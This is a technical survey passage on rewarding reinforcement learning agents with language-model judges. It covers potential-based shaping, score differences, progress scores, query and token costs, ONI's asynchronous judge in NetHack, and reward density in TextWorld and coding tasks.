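The scores cancel only if a situation gets the same score each time. If a judge gives it a 2 when the agent arrives and a 3 when the agent leaves, the difference remains in the return. Storing the score or using a fixed reward model avoids this. The proof does not require the score to be correct.

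### Choosing a potential

A poor potential leaves the best policy unchanged but can make it harder to find. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, studied agents that keep a table with an estimated value for every action in every situation, and proved that shaping has the same effect on learning as adding $\Phi(s)$ to the starting estimates. The number of steps an agent needs to first reach the goal may grow exponentially with the size of the task if the estimates start too low, but it grows much more slowly if they start high enough and actions have predictable results.

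The ideal potential is the value function of the best policy. With γ = 0.9 in the original four-turn game, that value is 0.729 at the start and rises to 0.81, 0.9 and 1 after each of the first three correct commands. When these values serve as the potential, a correct command earns exactly 0. A mistake on the first turn makes a win impossible and earns −0.729, and a mistake on the last turn earns −1. The agent can then choose well by looking only at the next reward. The exact value function of an unsolved game is unknown, but judges can come close, as they did in Wordle, where they matched a strong player's values almost perfectly.

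Ng and colleagues built approximate potentials from distances and subgoals. In one of their grid worlds, described by Klassen, the agent has to collect four numbered flags in order and then reach a goal. The potential was

$$\Phi = -\frac{5 - n - 0.5}{5}\,t$$

where $n$ is the number of flags collected and $t$ is an estimate of the steps needed to reach the goal directly. With $t$ fixed at 20, the potential starts at −18 and rises by 4 with each flag. A judge that can recognise finished subgoals could supply $n$ in a text game.

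Shaping does not always speed up learning by much. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* (2023) reports that a simulated humanoid robot learned only marginally faster with potential-based rewards than with ordinary added rewards. But changing the size of the potential-based rewards affected learning much less, which made them easier to tune.

### Score differences from a language model

Lin, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Noisy Feedback*, applied the idea to a language model's preferences. As in Motif, a network learns a score $\sigma$ from a judge's pairwise choices. Their pairs consist of consecutive situations, so the judge in effect says whether one step made things better or worse. The agent then receives the change in the score instead of the score itself:

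$$r_t = \sigma(s_t) - \sigma(s_{t-1})$$

The network again uses the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that the judge prefers $s_b$ to $s_a$ rises with $\sigma(s_b) - \sigma(s_a)$. An earlier workshop version, *A Reward Analysis of Reinforcement Learning from Large Language Model Feedback* (2024), reverses the sign of this difference in the model's sigmoid form. If $s_b$ scores one point higher, the misprinted formula gives a 27% chance that the judge prefers it, instead of 73%.

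The reward also lacks the form the theorem requires. A plain difference, $\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$, equals $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ only when γ is 1. With γ = 0.9, an agent that raises its score from 0 to 1 receives 1, and stepping back gives −1, discounted to −0.9, so a round trip yields a net reward of 0.1. The correct shaping term would give 0.9 for the step up and −1 for the step back, again discounted to −0.9, for a total of 0. With γ = 0.99, the net reward from the plain difference falls to 0.01.

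Apart from a small penalty, Lin and colleagues used the score differences as the whole reward, rather than adding them to the task's own reward. Without discounting, the differences add up to the final score minus the starting score, so the agent's goal is to finish in a situation that the network rates highly. The theorem only protects an existing goal, so it doesn't help here, where the judge's rankings define the goal. Setting the final score to 0 would remove that goal, because the sum would then depend only on the starting score.

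### Strong judges, weak judges and repeated questions

Lin and colleagues tested the method in three grid worlds, where the agent had to reach a target with zero, one or two locked doors in the way and find the right key for each door. The judges ranked 2,500 pairs for the world with no locked doors, 3,500 for the one with one, and 6,000 for the one with two. The researchers also used three simulated robot tasks, with 1,000 pairs each: balancing a pole on a cart, reaching for a target with an arm, and hopping forward on one leg.

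The table gives the judge's accuracy on pairs from the grid worlds, followed by that of the network trained on its rankings.

| Judge | No locked door | One locked door | Two locked doors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 100%, 100% | 98%, 98% | 99%, 99% |
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 93%, 98% | 89%, 97% | 90%, 96% |
| Mixtral | 76%, 89% | 65%, 74% | 60%, 66% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 69%, 77% | 54%, 55% | 58%, 66% |

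The network was usually more accurate than its judge, presumably because some of the judge's errors cancelled out over thousands of pairs. The judges had a lot of help. The workshop version includes a prompt for the two-door grid that lists the rooms in the order the agent must visit them, so the judge did not have to work out the route. The prompt's worked example also shows how to measure progress by counting squares.

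In the grid worlds, agents trained on score differences learned fastest and reached the highest final rewards when GPT-4 or the larger Llama was the judge. They did better than agents that received the score itself at every step, and at least as well as agents that received the task's own sparse reward for reaching the target. With the two weaker judges, agents learned neither of the locked-door tasks, whether they received scores or score differences.

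The results on the robot tasks were closer. With strong judges, differences did about as well as direct scores or slightly better, but with weak judges they did worse on the hopping task. The prompt for that task had the judge compare speeds, and the weak judges ended up encouraging faster movement instead of steady progress. Lin and colleagues acknowledged that these tasks were simple and that the method had little effect in the robot experiments.

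Both kinds of reward needed a correction to stop agents from exploiting them, usually a fixed penalty for every step. Agents trained on differences learned well with a range of penalties, many of which prevented agents trained on direct scores from learning. In the workshop version, Lin and colleagues also tried rescaling the differences, for example by giving every improvement the same reward. None of these changes generally helped, and random rescaling was clearly harmful in six of ten tests, so the sizes of the differences seem to carry useful information.

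To cope with weak judges, Lin and colleagues asked about each pair several times. The fraction of answers that favour a situation replaces the simple yes or no in the training loss. For a single pair, the loss is lowest when the score gap equals

$$\log\frac{w}{1-w}$$

where $w$ is the fraction of answers that favour the second situation. If four of five answers agree, the gap is about 1.4, and if three agree, it is about 0.4. An even split gives a gap of 0, so the agent gets no reward for a step that the judge cannot assess. With direct scores, the agent would still receive whatever score the two situations shared.

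They first tested repetition with artificial errors in the two-door grid. When only 60% of the rankings were correct, agents trained on one answer per pair earned almost nothing, while those trained on ten answers per pair came close to the best possible reward. This test favours repetition because the researchers drew new random errors for each copy of the data, so a majority vote among ten answers would be right about 73% of the time. By contrast, a real judge that misunderstands the task may give the same wrong answer all ten times.

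They then asked Mixtral about each pair five times in two grid worlds and two robot tasks. Agents trained on the resulting differences learned fastest and reached the highest rewards in all four. The gain was largest in the grid with one locked door, which used 2,200 pairs and therefore 11,000 queries.

### Partial progress on long computer tasks

Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026), in *TEV*, used score differences to train language model agents on much longer tasks, such as rebuilding a company database from six months of messy sales records. For each task, a program creates a complete and correct solution, then damages the input files in known ways. During training, another program, rather than a judge, compares the agent's files with the hidden solution and gives a progress score $\Phi$ between 0 and 1. A finished step earns no more credit than the weakest step it depends on, so correct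 totals based on wrong data earn nothing.

The reward for an attempt is

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 + 0.25\,\Phi(s_T) & \text{if the agent submits a correct solution} \\ 0.25\,\Phi(s_T) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where $s_T$ is the final state of the files. The agent receives the second part as it works, in the form of 0.25 times each change in $\Phi$.

Hu and colleagues deliberately broke the rule that the final potential must be 0. With a final potential of 0, the shaping rewards would add the same constant to the total reward of every attempt at a task. GRPO subtracts the group's average, so the constant would disappear, and GRPO would again have no differences to learn from when every attempt in a group failed. Shaping that follows the rule can help a method that assigns credit to individual steps, but not one that compares only the totals of whole attempts.

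Keeping the final progress score makes a group of attempts useful even when all of them fail. Hu and colleagues recorded 24 groups of eight attempts at database tasks, half by an untrained model and half by a trained one. All 192 attempts earned 0 for final success, but progress scores differed within every group. One attempt had built a complete database without submitting it.

This reward slightly changes the goal. A correct submission always earns 1.25 and a failure earns at most 0.25, so no single failure can score higher than a success, but a policy that succeeds less often can still have a higher average reward. Suppose one policy succeeds half the time and makes no progress when it fails, for an average of 0.625. Another succeeds 40% of the time but almost finishes whenever it fails, for an average of up to 0.65. The less successful policy can score higher only when the success rates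 are less than 20 percentage points apart.

Hu and colleagues compared rewards by training a 9-billion-parameter model and testing it on 18 difficult computing and mathematics tasks, with five attempts at each.

| Reward | Average score | Tasks solved at least once | GPU-hours per training step |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.25 | 1 of 18 | – |
| Final success only | 0.25 | 1 of 18 | 16.7 |
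| Final success plus the progress score each turn | 0.29 | 1 of 18 | 9.7 |
| Final success plus changes in the progress score | 0.29 | 2 of 18 | 9.0 |

Progress rewards improved the average score, while training on final success alone did not. Progress rewards also reduced the compute needed for each training step because they produced fewer groups with equal rewards, which the system has to discard and replace.

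The case for differences over direct scores is weaker. Their average scores were equal, and they differed by only one solved task. The two versions also credited actions differently, since each action got credit for all later rewards with differences but only for the same turn's reward with direct scores. Agents trained on direct scores did produce longer attempts, and they more often ran out of space before submitting.

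A language model judge could supply $\Phi$ for tasks without a hidden solution, but its mistakes would matter more than under strict shaping, because when every attempt in a group fails, only the progress score distinguishes one attempt from another. Hu and colleagues consider this safe in their system only because the score measures exact progress towards a known solution.

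## How many queries each design needs

Scoring every step requires far more queries to the judge per episode than scoring the whole episode once. The table gives the number of queries for a training run of $N$ episodes with $T$ steps each.

| Design | Queries | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict on each episode | $N$ | 10,000 for 10,000 episodes |
| Label for each step | $N \times T$ | 500,000 for 10,000 episodes of 50 steps |
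| Reward model trained on preferences | A fixed number of pairs | 500,000 in Motif, however long the agent trains |
| Stored labels, reused when a message recurs | The number of distinct messages | At most 25 in the locked-chest game |
| Reward code | A few per revision | At most 4 in Wang and colleagues' tests, about 80 programs in *Eureka* |

Some of these counts leave out other resources, such as *Eureka*'s training runs. A fixed set of pairs can also go out of date as the agent improves, as it did in Klissarov and colleagues' 2024 comparison, and the researcher then has to collect more pairs. If a line of code can check for success, a verdict needs no query. The comparisons below assume a goal that only a judge can assess.

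### When dense labels need fewer queries

In the locked-chest game, a random player needs 625 episodes on average to win once, so a judge that gives one verdict per episode answers about 625 queries before the first win. If the judge instead gives a label after every command, the idealised agent from the previous section needs about 20 episodes of four commands each, or about 80 queries.

Dense labels need fewer queries in total when they cut the number of episodes by more than a factor of $T$:

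$$N_{\text{label}} \times T < N_{\text{verdict}} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad \frac{N_{\text{verdict}}}{N_{\text{label}}} > T$$

Here the number of episodes falls by a factor of about 31, and $T$ is only 4.

The result can reverse if the agent already plays fairly well. Suppose it picks the right command with probability $p$ at every turn. It then needs $1/p^4$ episodes on average to win by chance. With labels, it needs an average of $1/p$ tries for each of the four commands, for a total of $4/p$ episodes and $16/p$ queries.

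| Chance of the right command | Queries with verdicts | Queries with labels |
|---|---|---|
| 20% (random play) | 625 | 80 |
| 30% | 123 | 53 |
| 40% | 39 | 40 |
| 50% | 16 | 32 |
| 80% | 2.4 | 20 |

Verdicts need fewer queries once the agent is right about 40% of the time, or about 60% for a ten-command solution. In an easy game, a language model agent may start above these levels, but a small network trained from scratch will not. These figures are idealised and mainly useful for comparison.

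Storing the judge's answers saves more queries when the judge labels single commands than when it gives verdicts on whole sequences. Whether a command brings the player closer to opening the chest depends only on the player's situation. The player can be in the first room with or without the key, or in the chest room without the key, with the key but the chest still locked, or with the chest unlocked. With five commands in each of these five situations, the judge has at most 25 different questions to answer. There are 625 possible sequences of commands, and storing the verdicts on them would halve the average number of queries before the first win, to 313.

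### Counting tokens

Providers charge for language models by the token, which is a word or part of a word. A query about a long history therefore costs more than one about a single message. Suppose an episode has 50 turns of 100 tokens each. A judge that gives one final verdict reads 5,000 tokens. A judge that labels every turn and rereads the history each time reads 100 tokens, then 200, and so on up to 5,000:

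$$100 \times (1 + 2 + \dots + 50) = 100 \times \frac{50 \times 51}{2} = 127{,}500$$

That is 25.5 times as much. In general, labelling with the full history multiplies the amount of text read by $(T+1)/2$ and the number of answers by $T$.

Most of this reading is repetition, and prompt caching makes it cheaper. The provider stores the results of processing the beginning of a prompt and reuses them when the next prompt begins the same way. According to OpenAI's *Pricing* page, cached input to its recent models costs a tenth of the normal price. OpenAI charges 1.25 times the normal price to add text to the cache, and only prompts of at least 1,024 tokens can be cached.

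Under these rules, the first ten queries in the example are too short to cache, so together they still cost 5,500 tokens. The other 40 cost the same as 17,950 uncached tokens. The whole episode therefore costs the same as 23,450 uncached tokens instead of 127,500, which is still 4.7 times the cost of reading it once for a verdict.

The minimum prompt length for caching has a large effect on cost. In 2025, Anthropic's *prompt caching* page listed a minimum of 4,096 tokens for Claude Haiku 4.5. With that minimum and the same prices, the example would cost the equivalent of about 92,300 tokens, because the first 40 queries would be too short to cache.

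To get the discount, the prompt also has to start with the instructions and the oldest turns and end with the newest turn. If the researcher drops the oldest turn to save space, the beginning changes and the discount disappears. The cache can also expire between queries if the environment is slow. Unless another query refreshes it, it lasts 30 minutes by default at OpenAI and five minutes for Claude models on Google Cloud, according to Google Cloud's *prompt caching* page. Caching saves little time on short prompts. OpenAI's *Prompt Caching 201* describes tests in which it reduced the wait for the first token by 7% for prompts of 1,024 tokens and by 67% for those above 150,000.

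A simpler way to avoid rereading is to wait until the episode ends and have the judge label all 50 turns in one answer. The judge then reads 5,000 tokens, the same as for a verdict, and labels each turn knowing what happened later, which improved the ratings in *Sotopia-RL*. The delay doesn't affect an agent that updates its policy only after a batch of finished episodes. But the whole episode has to fit in one prompt, and the judge has to match each label to the right turn.

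How much the judge's reading matters depends on the agent. A language model agent that rereads the history before every turn already processes 127,500 tokens per episode, so a judge of the same size that also rereads it every turn roughly doubles the number of tokens processed. But a small network playing NetHack can take tens of thousands of steps a second, far more than any judge can read.

### A judge that works while the agent trains

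Motif avoids this bottleneck by collecting its preferences before training, but it needs recorded games to do so. Zheng, Henaff and colleagues (2024), in *Online Intrinsic Rewards for Decision Making Agents from Large Language Model Feedback*, point out that these games came from agents that had trained on the NetHack score for a billion steps. Motif therefore needs an extra billion steps before the new agent starts to learn, and a dense reward to train the agents that produce the data. A researcher who already had a dense reward for the task might not need a judge.

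Their own system, ONI (short for online intrinsic rewards), labels messages from the agent's current games. It runs 480 copies of NetHack at once and trains the agent with a form of PPO. The judge, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, runs on a separate machine. It works asynchronously, which means that the agent never waits for an answer:

1. The agent plays, and the system puts messages without a label in a queue.
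2. The judge takes the newest message first, analyses it much as Motif's judge did and gives a label.
3. Another process stores the label and, in two of the three versions, uses it to train a reward model.
4. The agent receives rewards from whatever labels or reward model the system has at that moment.

The system ran about 32,000 steps a second without a judge, 30,000 with one, and 26,000 when it also trained a classifier.

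Zheng and colleagues compared three ways of turning the judge's answers into a reward:

| Version | Judge's answer | Reward | Messages the judge has not seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | Whether one message is helpful | 1 for a helpful message, otherwise 0 | 0 |
| Classifier | Whether one message is helpful | 1 if a network gives the message more than a 50% chance of being helpful, otherwise 0 | The network predicts the label |
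| Ranking | Which of two messages is better, or neither | A score learned from the preferences, or 0 if it is below average | The network predicts the score |

The instructions for yes-or-no labels told the judge to count only "extremely helpful" messages as helpful. Their four examples included "You hear someone counting money", which was helpful because it means that gold is near, and "That door is closed", which was not. The system used Motif's formula to reduce the rewards for repeated messages, then multiplied the result by a fixed weight and added it to the task's reward.

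A training run covered 2 billion steps in 19 to 20 hours. In that time the judge labelled about 810,000 messages, so it labelled at most about 0.04% of the observations. This is about 11.5 labels a second, while the agent took about 28,500 steps a second. At the judge's speed, labelling every step would take

$$\frac{2{,}000{,}000{,}000}{11.5 \times 60 \times 60 \times 24 \times 365} \approx 5.5 \text{ years}$$

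The figure of 0.04% understates how much of the game the labels covered, because each label is reused whenever the same message appears again. In one run that kept a single copy of each message, Zheng and colleagues counted only about 70,000, which the judge could label in less than two hours. But the agent in that run failed to learn, and a better agent would probably see more of the game. The count also treats messages as distinct when they differ only in details such as the amount of gold in "5 gold pieces", which a program could remove before storing the message.

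### What the agents learned from so few labels

Zheng and colleagues tested the three versions on four NetHack tasks: raising the game score, reaching the staircase on the third level, reaching the staircase on the fourth level, and finding the Oracle. Agents trained on the task's reward alone did reasonably well on the score and failed completely on the other three. Without Motif's extra billion steps, the classifier version matched Motif on every task except the Oracle, where it still did well. When agents received no reward from the task, the classifier version beat Motif on three of four measures of progress.

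The classifier did only slightly better than the lookup table in every task, probably because useful messages such as "You find a hidden passage" recur often in the early game. Its advantage should grow in games where messages seldom repeat word for word.

Ranking gave no significant gain over yes-or-no labels, although a yes-or-no label gives the same reward for a few gold pieces as for hundreds. Using the classifier's probability as the reward, instead of rounding it to 0 or 1, also made little difference, possibly because the probabilities were close to 0 or 1 by the end of training. So a reward with two values was enough in these tasks, as long as it arrived often. Zheng and colleagues suspect that ranking would help more later in the game, where messages are more varied.

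Both yes-or-no versions still learned with only a tenth of the judge's labels. With a hundredth, the lookup table's performance dropped sharply, but the classifier did about as well as before. At the judge's usual speed, a hundredth is roughly 8,100 labels for 2 billion steps. Running the judge on four graphics processors instead of one produced many more labels but did not significantly improve the agents, which suggests that many of the labels were redundant.

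Zheng and colleagues also ran Motif with the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 as the judge and found no significant difference on the score and Oracle tasks. In the original Motif experiments with Llama 2, a larger judge had clearly helped. A small recent model may therefore be good enough for simple messages, though this result is weak evidence about harder judgements.

Removing duplicates can do harm when the judge compares pairs. In the failed run with 70,000 messages, the judge ranked pairs drawn at random from the list of distinct messages. The empty message, which the agent sees most of the time, appeared in only about one pair in 35,000, so the reward model had little chance to learn its score. When Zheng and colleagues kept the duplicates, common messages appeared in more pairs and the agent learned. A lookup table can safely store one answer per message, but a reward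 model's training data needs to reflect how often the agent sees each message.

Training can even run without a judge. Zheng and colleagues adapted ELLM by adding up a stored vector, or list of numbers, for each word in a message and measuring the sum's similarity to a fixed goal. The method was fast and performed nearly as well as the others on the standard tasks. But it could not distinguish "collect gold but do not kill monsters" from the opposite instruction, because the two contain almost the same words. Agents trained on these two goals behaved almost identically, whereas ONI's judge produced one agent that mostly fought and one that mostly collected gold. A small language model that turns whole sentences into vectors might have captured more of the meaning, but it slowed training from 28,000 steps a second to 1,400, even with the vectors stored for reuse.

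### Choosing which steps to ask about

ONI's judge labels the newest message first, which is easy to program but ignores how useful the label will be. Zheng and colleagues suggest prioritizing messages the reward model is uncertain about. A label for "You kill the jackal!" adds little if the reward model has already been trained on many similar messages.

Another option is to ask only about the steps that decide the episode. Tan, Yan and Yang (2025), in *LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, had GPT-4o find these steps itself. Their method, ULTRA, starts with an agent that has already trained but plays imperfectly. A program describes some of its past episodes in words, and GPT-4o picks out the critical states, those where the agent's action strongly affects later rewards. It also explains what the agent did well or badly there and suggests better actions. Training then continues, and whenever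 the agent reaches a critical state, GPT-4o adds a reward $r^{\text{LLM}}$ to the environment's own reward $r^{\text{env}}$:

$$r = \begin{cases} r^{\text{env}} + \alpha\, r^{\text{LLM}} & \text{in a critical state} \\ r^{\text{env}} & \text{elsewhere} \end{cases}$$

The weight $\alpha$ was 0.5 in the video game Pong and 0.1 in three simulated robot tasks. In a critical state, the agent could also take the suggested action instead of its own.

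If GPT-4o reads $H$ past episodes and is then queried only at the $C$ critical states in each of $N$ new episodes, the total is about $H + N \times C$ queries, compared with $N \times T$ for querying it at every step of episodes with $T$ steps. With 100 past episodes and 10,000 new episodes of 50 steps, each containing five critical states, that is 50,100 queries instead of 500,000. The saving is hard to predict because $C$ depends on which states the agent visits.

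The table shows average returns in Pong and in Hopper, where a one-legged robot has to hop forward. The other methods all start from the imperfect agent in the first row.

| Training | Pong | Hopper |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 0.3 | 3,572 |
| GPT-4o chooses the states, a novelty bonus supplies the reward | 0.35 | 3,789 |
| A trained network chooses the states, GPT-4o supplies the reward | 0.4 | 3,802 |
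| GPT-4o chooses the states and supplies the reward | 0.5 | 3,891 |
| GPT-4o also suggests actions | 0.8 | 3,987 |

GPT-4o's choice of states and its rewards both seem to help, but the differences in the middle rows are small, and the Pong scores varied by 0.1 to 0.2 between runs. The best result also depended on GPT-4o choosing some of the actions, not only supplying rewards. Tan and colleagues did not compare ULTRA with a judge that rewards every step, so the experiment does not show how much selective querying lowers performance. A lookup table of critical states is more useful in Pong, where the positions lie on an 80 by 80 grid, than for a robot that seldom returns to exactly the same position.

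A simple program can sometimes select what the language model judges. Most NetHack screens show no message, so skipping them leaves only a tenth to a fifth of the queries. In a text adventure, the program could skip commands that produced "Nothing happens".

### What the queries cost in late 2026

Querying a language model at every step is now affordable for many text games. Franzen (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*, lists GPT-6 Luna, a small model for simple jobs, at \$0.10 per million input tokens and \$0.50 per million output tokens. GPT-6.2 Sol, a stronger model released in November, costs \$2 and \$10, with cached input at \$0.10, according to the price tracker *GPT-6.2 Sol API Pricing & Speed* (2026).

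The next table applies these prices to 10,000 episodes of 50 turns, with 100 tokens per turn. Each query also contains 500 tokens of instructions, and the judge writes 100 tokens for every verdict, label or comparison. The preference row assumes 500,000 pairs of 100-token descriptions, and the stored-label row assumes 70,000 distinct messages of 100 tokens.

| Design | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6.2 Sol |
|---|---|---|
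| Verdict on each episode | \$6 | \$120 |
| Label per turn, full history, no prompt caching | \$178 | \$3,550 |
| Label per turn, full history, with prompt caching | \$50 | \$860 |
| Label per turn, latest turn only | \$55 | \$1,100 |
| All turns labelled in one query after the episode | \$31 | \$610 |
| Preferences for a reward model | \$60 | \$1,200 |
| Stored labels | \$8 | \$154 |

With caching, showing the judge the full history costs slightly less than showing it only the latest turn. Prompts with only the latest turn have 600 tokens, which is too few to cache, so their instructions cost full price every time. Labelling all the turns in one query is cheaper than either.

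Writing reward code needs a stronger model but very few queries. GPT-6.2 Astra costs \$8 per million tokens of input and \$40 per million of output, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra API Pricing & Speed* (2026). If each query uses 5,000 tokens of input and 5,000 of output, four queries cost about \$1, and generating the 80 programs in a search like *Eureka*'s costs about \$19. The 80 training runs would usually cost more. If each took as long as one of ONI's, they would take about 65 days in total on the same equipment.

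For training runs as long as ONI's, the cost still depends heavily on the design. With the same assumptions about prompts and answers, labelling all 2 billion steps with GPT-6 Luna would cost about \$220,000, while labelling 810,000 messages would cost about \$89 and labelling 8,100 would cost less than \$1.

Preferences collected before training can cost less than the table shows, because the answers aren't needed immediately. OpenAI charges half price for batched requests to GPT-6 models, which would reduce the cost of the 500,000 comparisons with Luna to about \$30. A judge that has to answer while the agent trains can benefit less from this discount.

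The costs in the table are also based on short answers. If Luna wrote 2,000 tokens of reasoning before each label instead of 100, the output for 500,000 labels would cost \$500 instead of \$25. For a judge that reasons at length, the number of answers can affect the cost more than the amount of text it reads.

In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, written for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman and Bye (2026) estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. For example, answering PhD-level science questions with 75% accuracy cost \$0.30 a question in January 2025 and \$0.0004 less than 18 months later. The decline is fastest for new abilities and slows to 4.7-fold a year after two years. The slower rate is probably the better guide for a simple judge, because small models have been able to label NetHack messages since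 2024.

Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found much slower price declines using listed prices for 3,208 models. Adjusted for quality, prices roughly halved each year, but the price of the same model fell by only about 10% a year. Roodman and Bye instead follow the cheapest model that reaches a given score, so their figure applies best to a researcher who keeps switching to the cheapest adequate judge. A researcher who keeps the same judge, perhaps to keep new results comparable with old ones, should expect a much smaller saving. Zhu also found that the price of a completed task had stopped falling, because reasoning models used more tokens as each token became cheaper.

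## Measured learning speed in text games and related tasks

Rewarding an agent at every turn is now practical in many text games, but it is useful only if the agent learns faster. A small network picks a command such as *open chest* in one step, whereas a language model agent chooses it token by token and ends it with a special marker. The game responds only after the marker, so the agent receives no reward until it has written the whole command.

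### How a turn's reward reaches each word

In their TextWorld experiments, Wang and Ammanabrolu attached the turn's reward to the end marker and gave every other token a reward of 0. The agent also reads the game's replies, but the update excludes their tokens because the agent did not write them.

With PPO, the value network passes the reward back to earlier tokens. Let $V_i$ be its estimate of the expected return just before token $i$, and $r_i$ the reward attached to that token. The token changes the outlook by

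$$\delta_i = r_i + \gamma V_{i+1} - V_i$$

and its advantage also counts the changes that follow:

$$\hat{A}_i = \delta_i + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{i+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{i+2} + \dots$$

The number $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets the weight given to later changes. The sum continues to the end of the episode, so a reward for winning can count toward the first command.

Suppose the agent in the locked-chest game has one turn left, stands beside the unlocked chest and picks commands at random. It writes *open chest* and wins. The table uses γ = 1 and λ = 0.95.

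| Token | Reward | Advantage with an untrained value network | Advantage with an accurate value network |
|---|---|---|---|
| *open* | 0 | 0.72 | 0.8 |
| *chest* | 0 | 0.76 | 0 |
| End marker | 1 | 0.8 | 0 |

The untrained network estimates 0.2 before every token, so the prediction error comes at the end, and earlier tokens receive slightly less credit. Only one of the five commands starts with *open*, so the accurate network raises its estimate to 1 as soon as the agent writes that word, and that token receives all the credit.

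Discounting also works per token, which shrinks later rewards much more than discounting per turn. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 tokens away counts for only 37% of its value. In one pair of training runs on the four-command quests, identical except for γ, Wang and Ammanabrolu's agent reached 78% success with γ = 1 and 66% with γ = 0.99.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *ERA*, doubted that a value network can reliably estimate the value of a half-written response. Their agent, a 3-billion-parameter model that takes camera images as input, writes out its reasoning before each action. They had the value network make one estimate per turn and applied the resulting advantage to every token in the response. This raised success from 48% to 60% on types of household task that the agent had not practised, and from 35.4% to 43.8% on unfamiliar robot-arm tasks.

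### Denser rewards from the game engine

Wang and Ammanabrolu varied how often a 7-billion-parameter model received rewards in TextWorld games. The game engine supplied all the rewards, so the results show the effect of reward frequency separately from the quality of a language model judge. They trained on 3,000 episodes per setting and tested each agent on 100 new games. The untrained model won about 29% of them.

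| Average steps per reward | Success with PPO | Success with RLOO |
|---|---|---|
| 10.22 (sparse) | 41% | 35% |
| 2.89 (medium) | 29% | 55% |
| 1.17 (densest) | 58% | 55% |

RLOO, short for REINFORCE leave-one-out, needs no value network. The agent attempts the same task $G$ times, and the method compares each attempt's reward with the average of the others:

$$\hat{A}_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j \neq i} r_j$$

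If one of eight attempts wins, its advantage is 1 and each failed attempt's advantage is −1/7, or about −0.14. Each attempt's baseline excludes its own reward, so the update is unbiased, or correct on average. For the same group, GRPO gives advantages of 2.65 and −0.38.

The densest rewards beat sparse ones with both algorithms, but PPO with medium-density rewards did not improve on the untrained model. Wang and Ammanabrolu conclude that researchers need to match reward density to the algorithm. They also warn that badly designed intermediate rewards can mislead an agent, although the engine's rewards are unlikely to do so.

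One possible reason RLOO's results were identical in the two denser settings is that the method, in its usual form, adds up all the rewards in an attempt and gives every token the same advantage. Extra rewards then help distinguish a nearly successful attempt from a hopeless one, but they do not show which command made the difference. Medium density may already be enough to distinguish the attempts.

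Chance could account for part of the pattern. With 100 test games, a success rate near 50% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, and Wang and Ammanabrolu report only one figure per setting. PPO's drop from 41% to 29% is therefore weaker evidence than RLOO's rise from 35% to 55%. The figures also come from a fixed amount of training, so it is unclear whether the agents with sparse rewards would eventually have caught up.

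The training algorithm and model size changed the results at least as much as reward density did. On the four-command quests, a 1.5-billion-parameter model went from 15% success to 88% with PPO, 51% with RLOO and 18% with GRPO. A 7-billion-parameter model came close to 100% with both PPO and RLOO. On eight-command quests, the smaller model reached 59% with PPO but stayed at zero with RLOO.

PPO also did better with more turns, reaching 55% on the four-command quests with a limit of six turns and 88% with a limit of 16. A longer limit lets an agent recover from mistakes, so more of its episodes end in a win that it can learn from.

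Solved examples saved more training than any of these changes. A model that imitated 60 solutions and then trained with reinforcement learning for 400 episodes reached 85%, close to the 88% reached by a model trained for 5,000 episodes without examples. Imitating 100 solutions without reinforcement learning gave 95% on the same kind of quest, but only 55% on the eight-command version. Researchers who can obtain a few dozen solutions may therefore benefit more from them than from a judge.

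Dense rewards seem to help more on longer tasks. Chen and colleagues used rules in the simulator to add rewards for reaching subgoals and for good behaviour, such as avoiding commands that the simulator cannot carry out. Success on unfamiliar household tasks, which often take more than 20 steps, rose from 46% to 60%, while success on the shorter robot-arm tasks rose by only 2.1 points. Similarly, in NetHack, a judge's rewards mattered most for staircases that agents never reached with the task's reward alone.

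Chen and colleagues found that either type of extra reward gave only a limited gain on its own. Without prior training on examples, their model scored zero on every task even after reinforcement learning, so frequent rewards did not make up for missing basic skills.

### Real tests and tests written by a judge

Most software has no known solution path, but a program can test it. Wang and Ammanabrolu trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on 90 tasks from SWE-Gym, a collection of real bugs and feature requests, and evaluated it on 25 others. They compared rewards from each task's own tests with rewards from tests a language model had written.

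| Reward | Result after training |
|---|---|
| 1 if the code passes all the real tests, otherwise 0 | 4.2% |
| Share of the real tests passed | 22% |
| Tests written by GPT-4.1 | 9.3% |
| Tests written by CodeRM-8B, a small model for this purpose | 7.2% |

The untrained model scored 4%, so it learned very little from the all-or-nothing reward. Wang and Ammanabrolu call the share of tests passed a dense reward, although it arrives only at the end of the attempt. This reward helps GRPO as partial credit did in the film quotation experiment, because failed attempts no longer all get the same reward.

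The comparison somewhat favours that reward because it is based on the share of tests passed, the same measure Wang and Ammanabrolu use to evaluate these tasks. The test set is also small, with each task worth 4 percentage points. The gap between GPT-4.1's tests and the all-or-nothing reward suggests that an agent can learn more from a fallible judge with a graded scale than from a perfect check that almost always returns 0, but the gap is hard to interpret because it is about the size of one task.

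The agent also needed enough tool calls per attempt. Training brought no improvement with a limit of 10, and the 22% result required a limit of 40.

Wang and Ammanabrolu advise using real tests wherever they exist. This advice should still hold for newer models, since tests written by a judge model rely on guesses about what the software should do. But GPT-4.1 is old by late 2026, and a current judge would probably narrow the gap.

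### A graded score from the judge's probabilities

A judge that must answer with a whole number discards information whenever it hesitates between two. Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, recover this information from the probabilities that the model assigns to each possible answer. The judge rates an attempt on a scale with 20 levels, and the score is the average level, weighted by probability:

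$$R = \sum_{g=1}^{20} p_g \, g$$

If the judge assigns a 60% probability to level 15 and 40% to level 16, the score is 15.4, whereas an ordinary judge would return 15. Kwok and colleagues then rescale the score to between 0 and 1, giving about 0.76. To reduce errors further, they average over repeated queries and over separate criteria, such as whether the attempt meets the specification and whether its logs contain errors.

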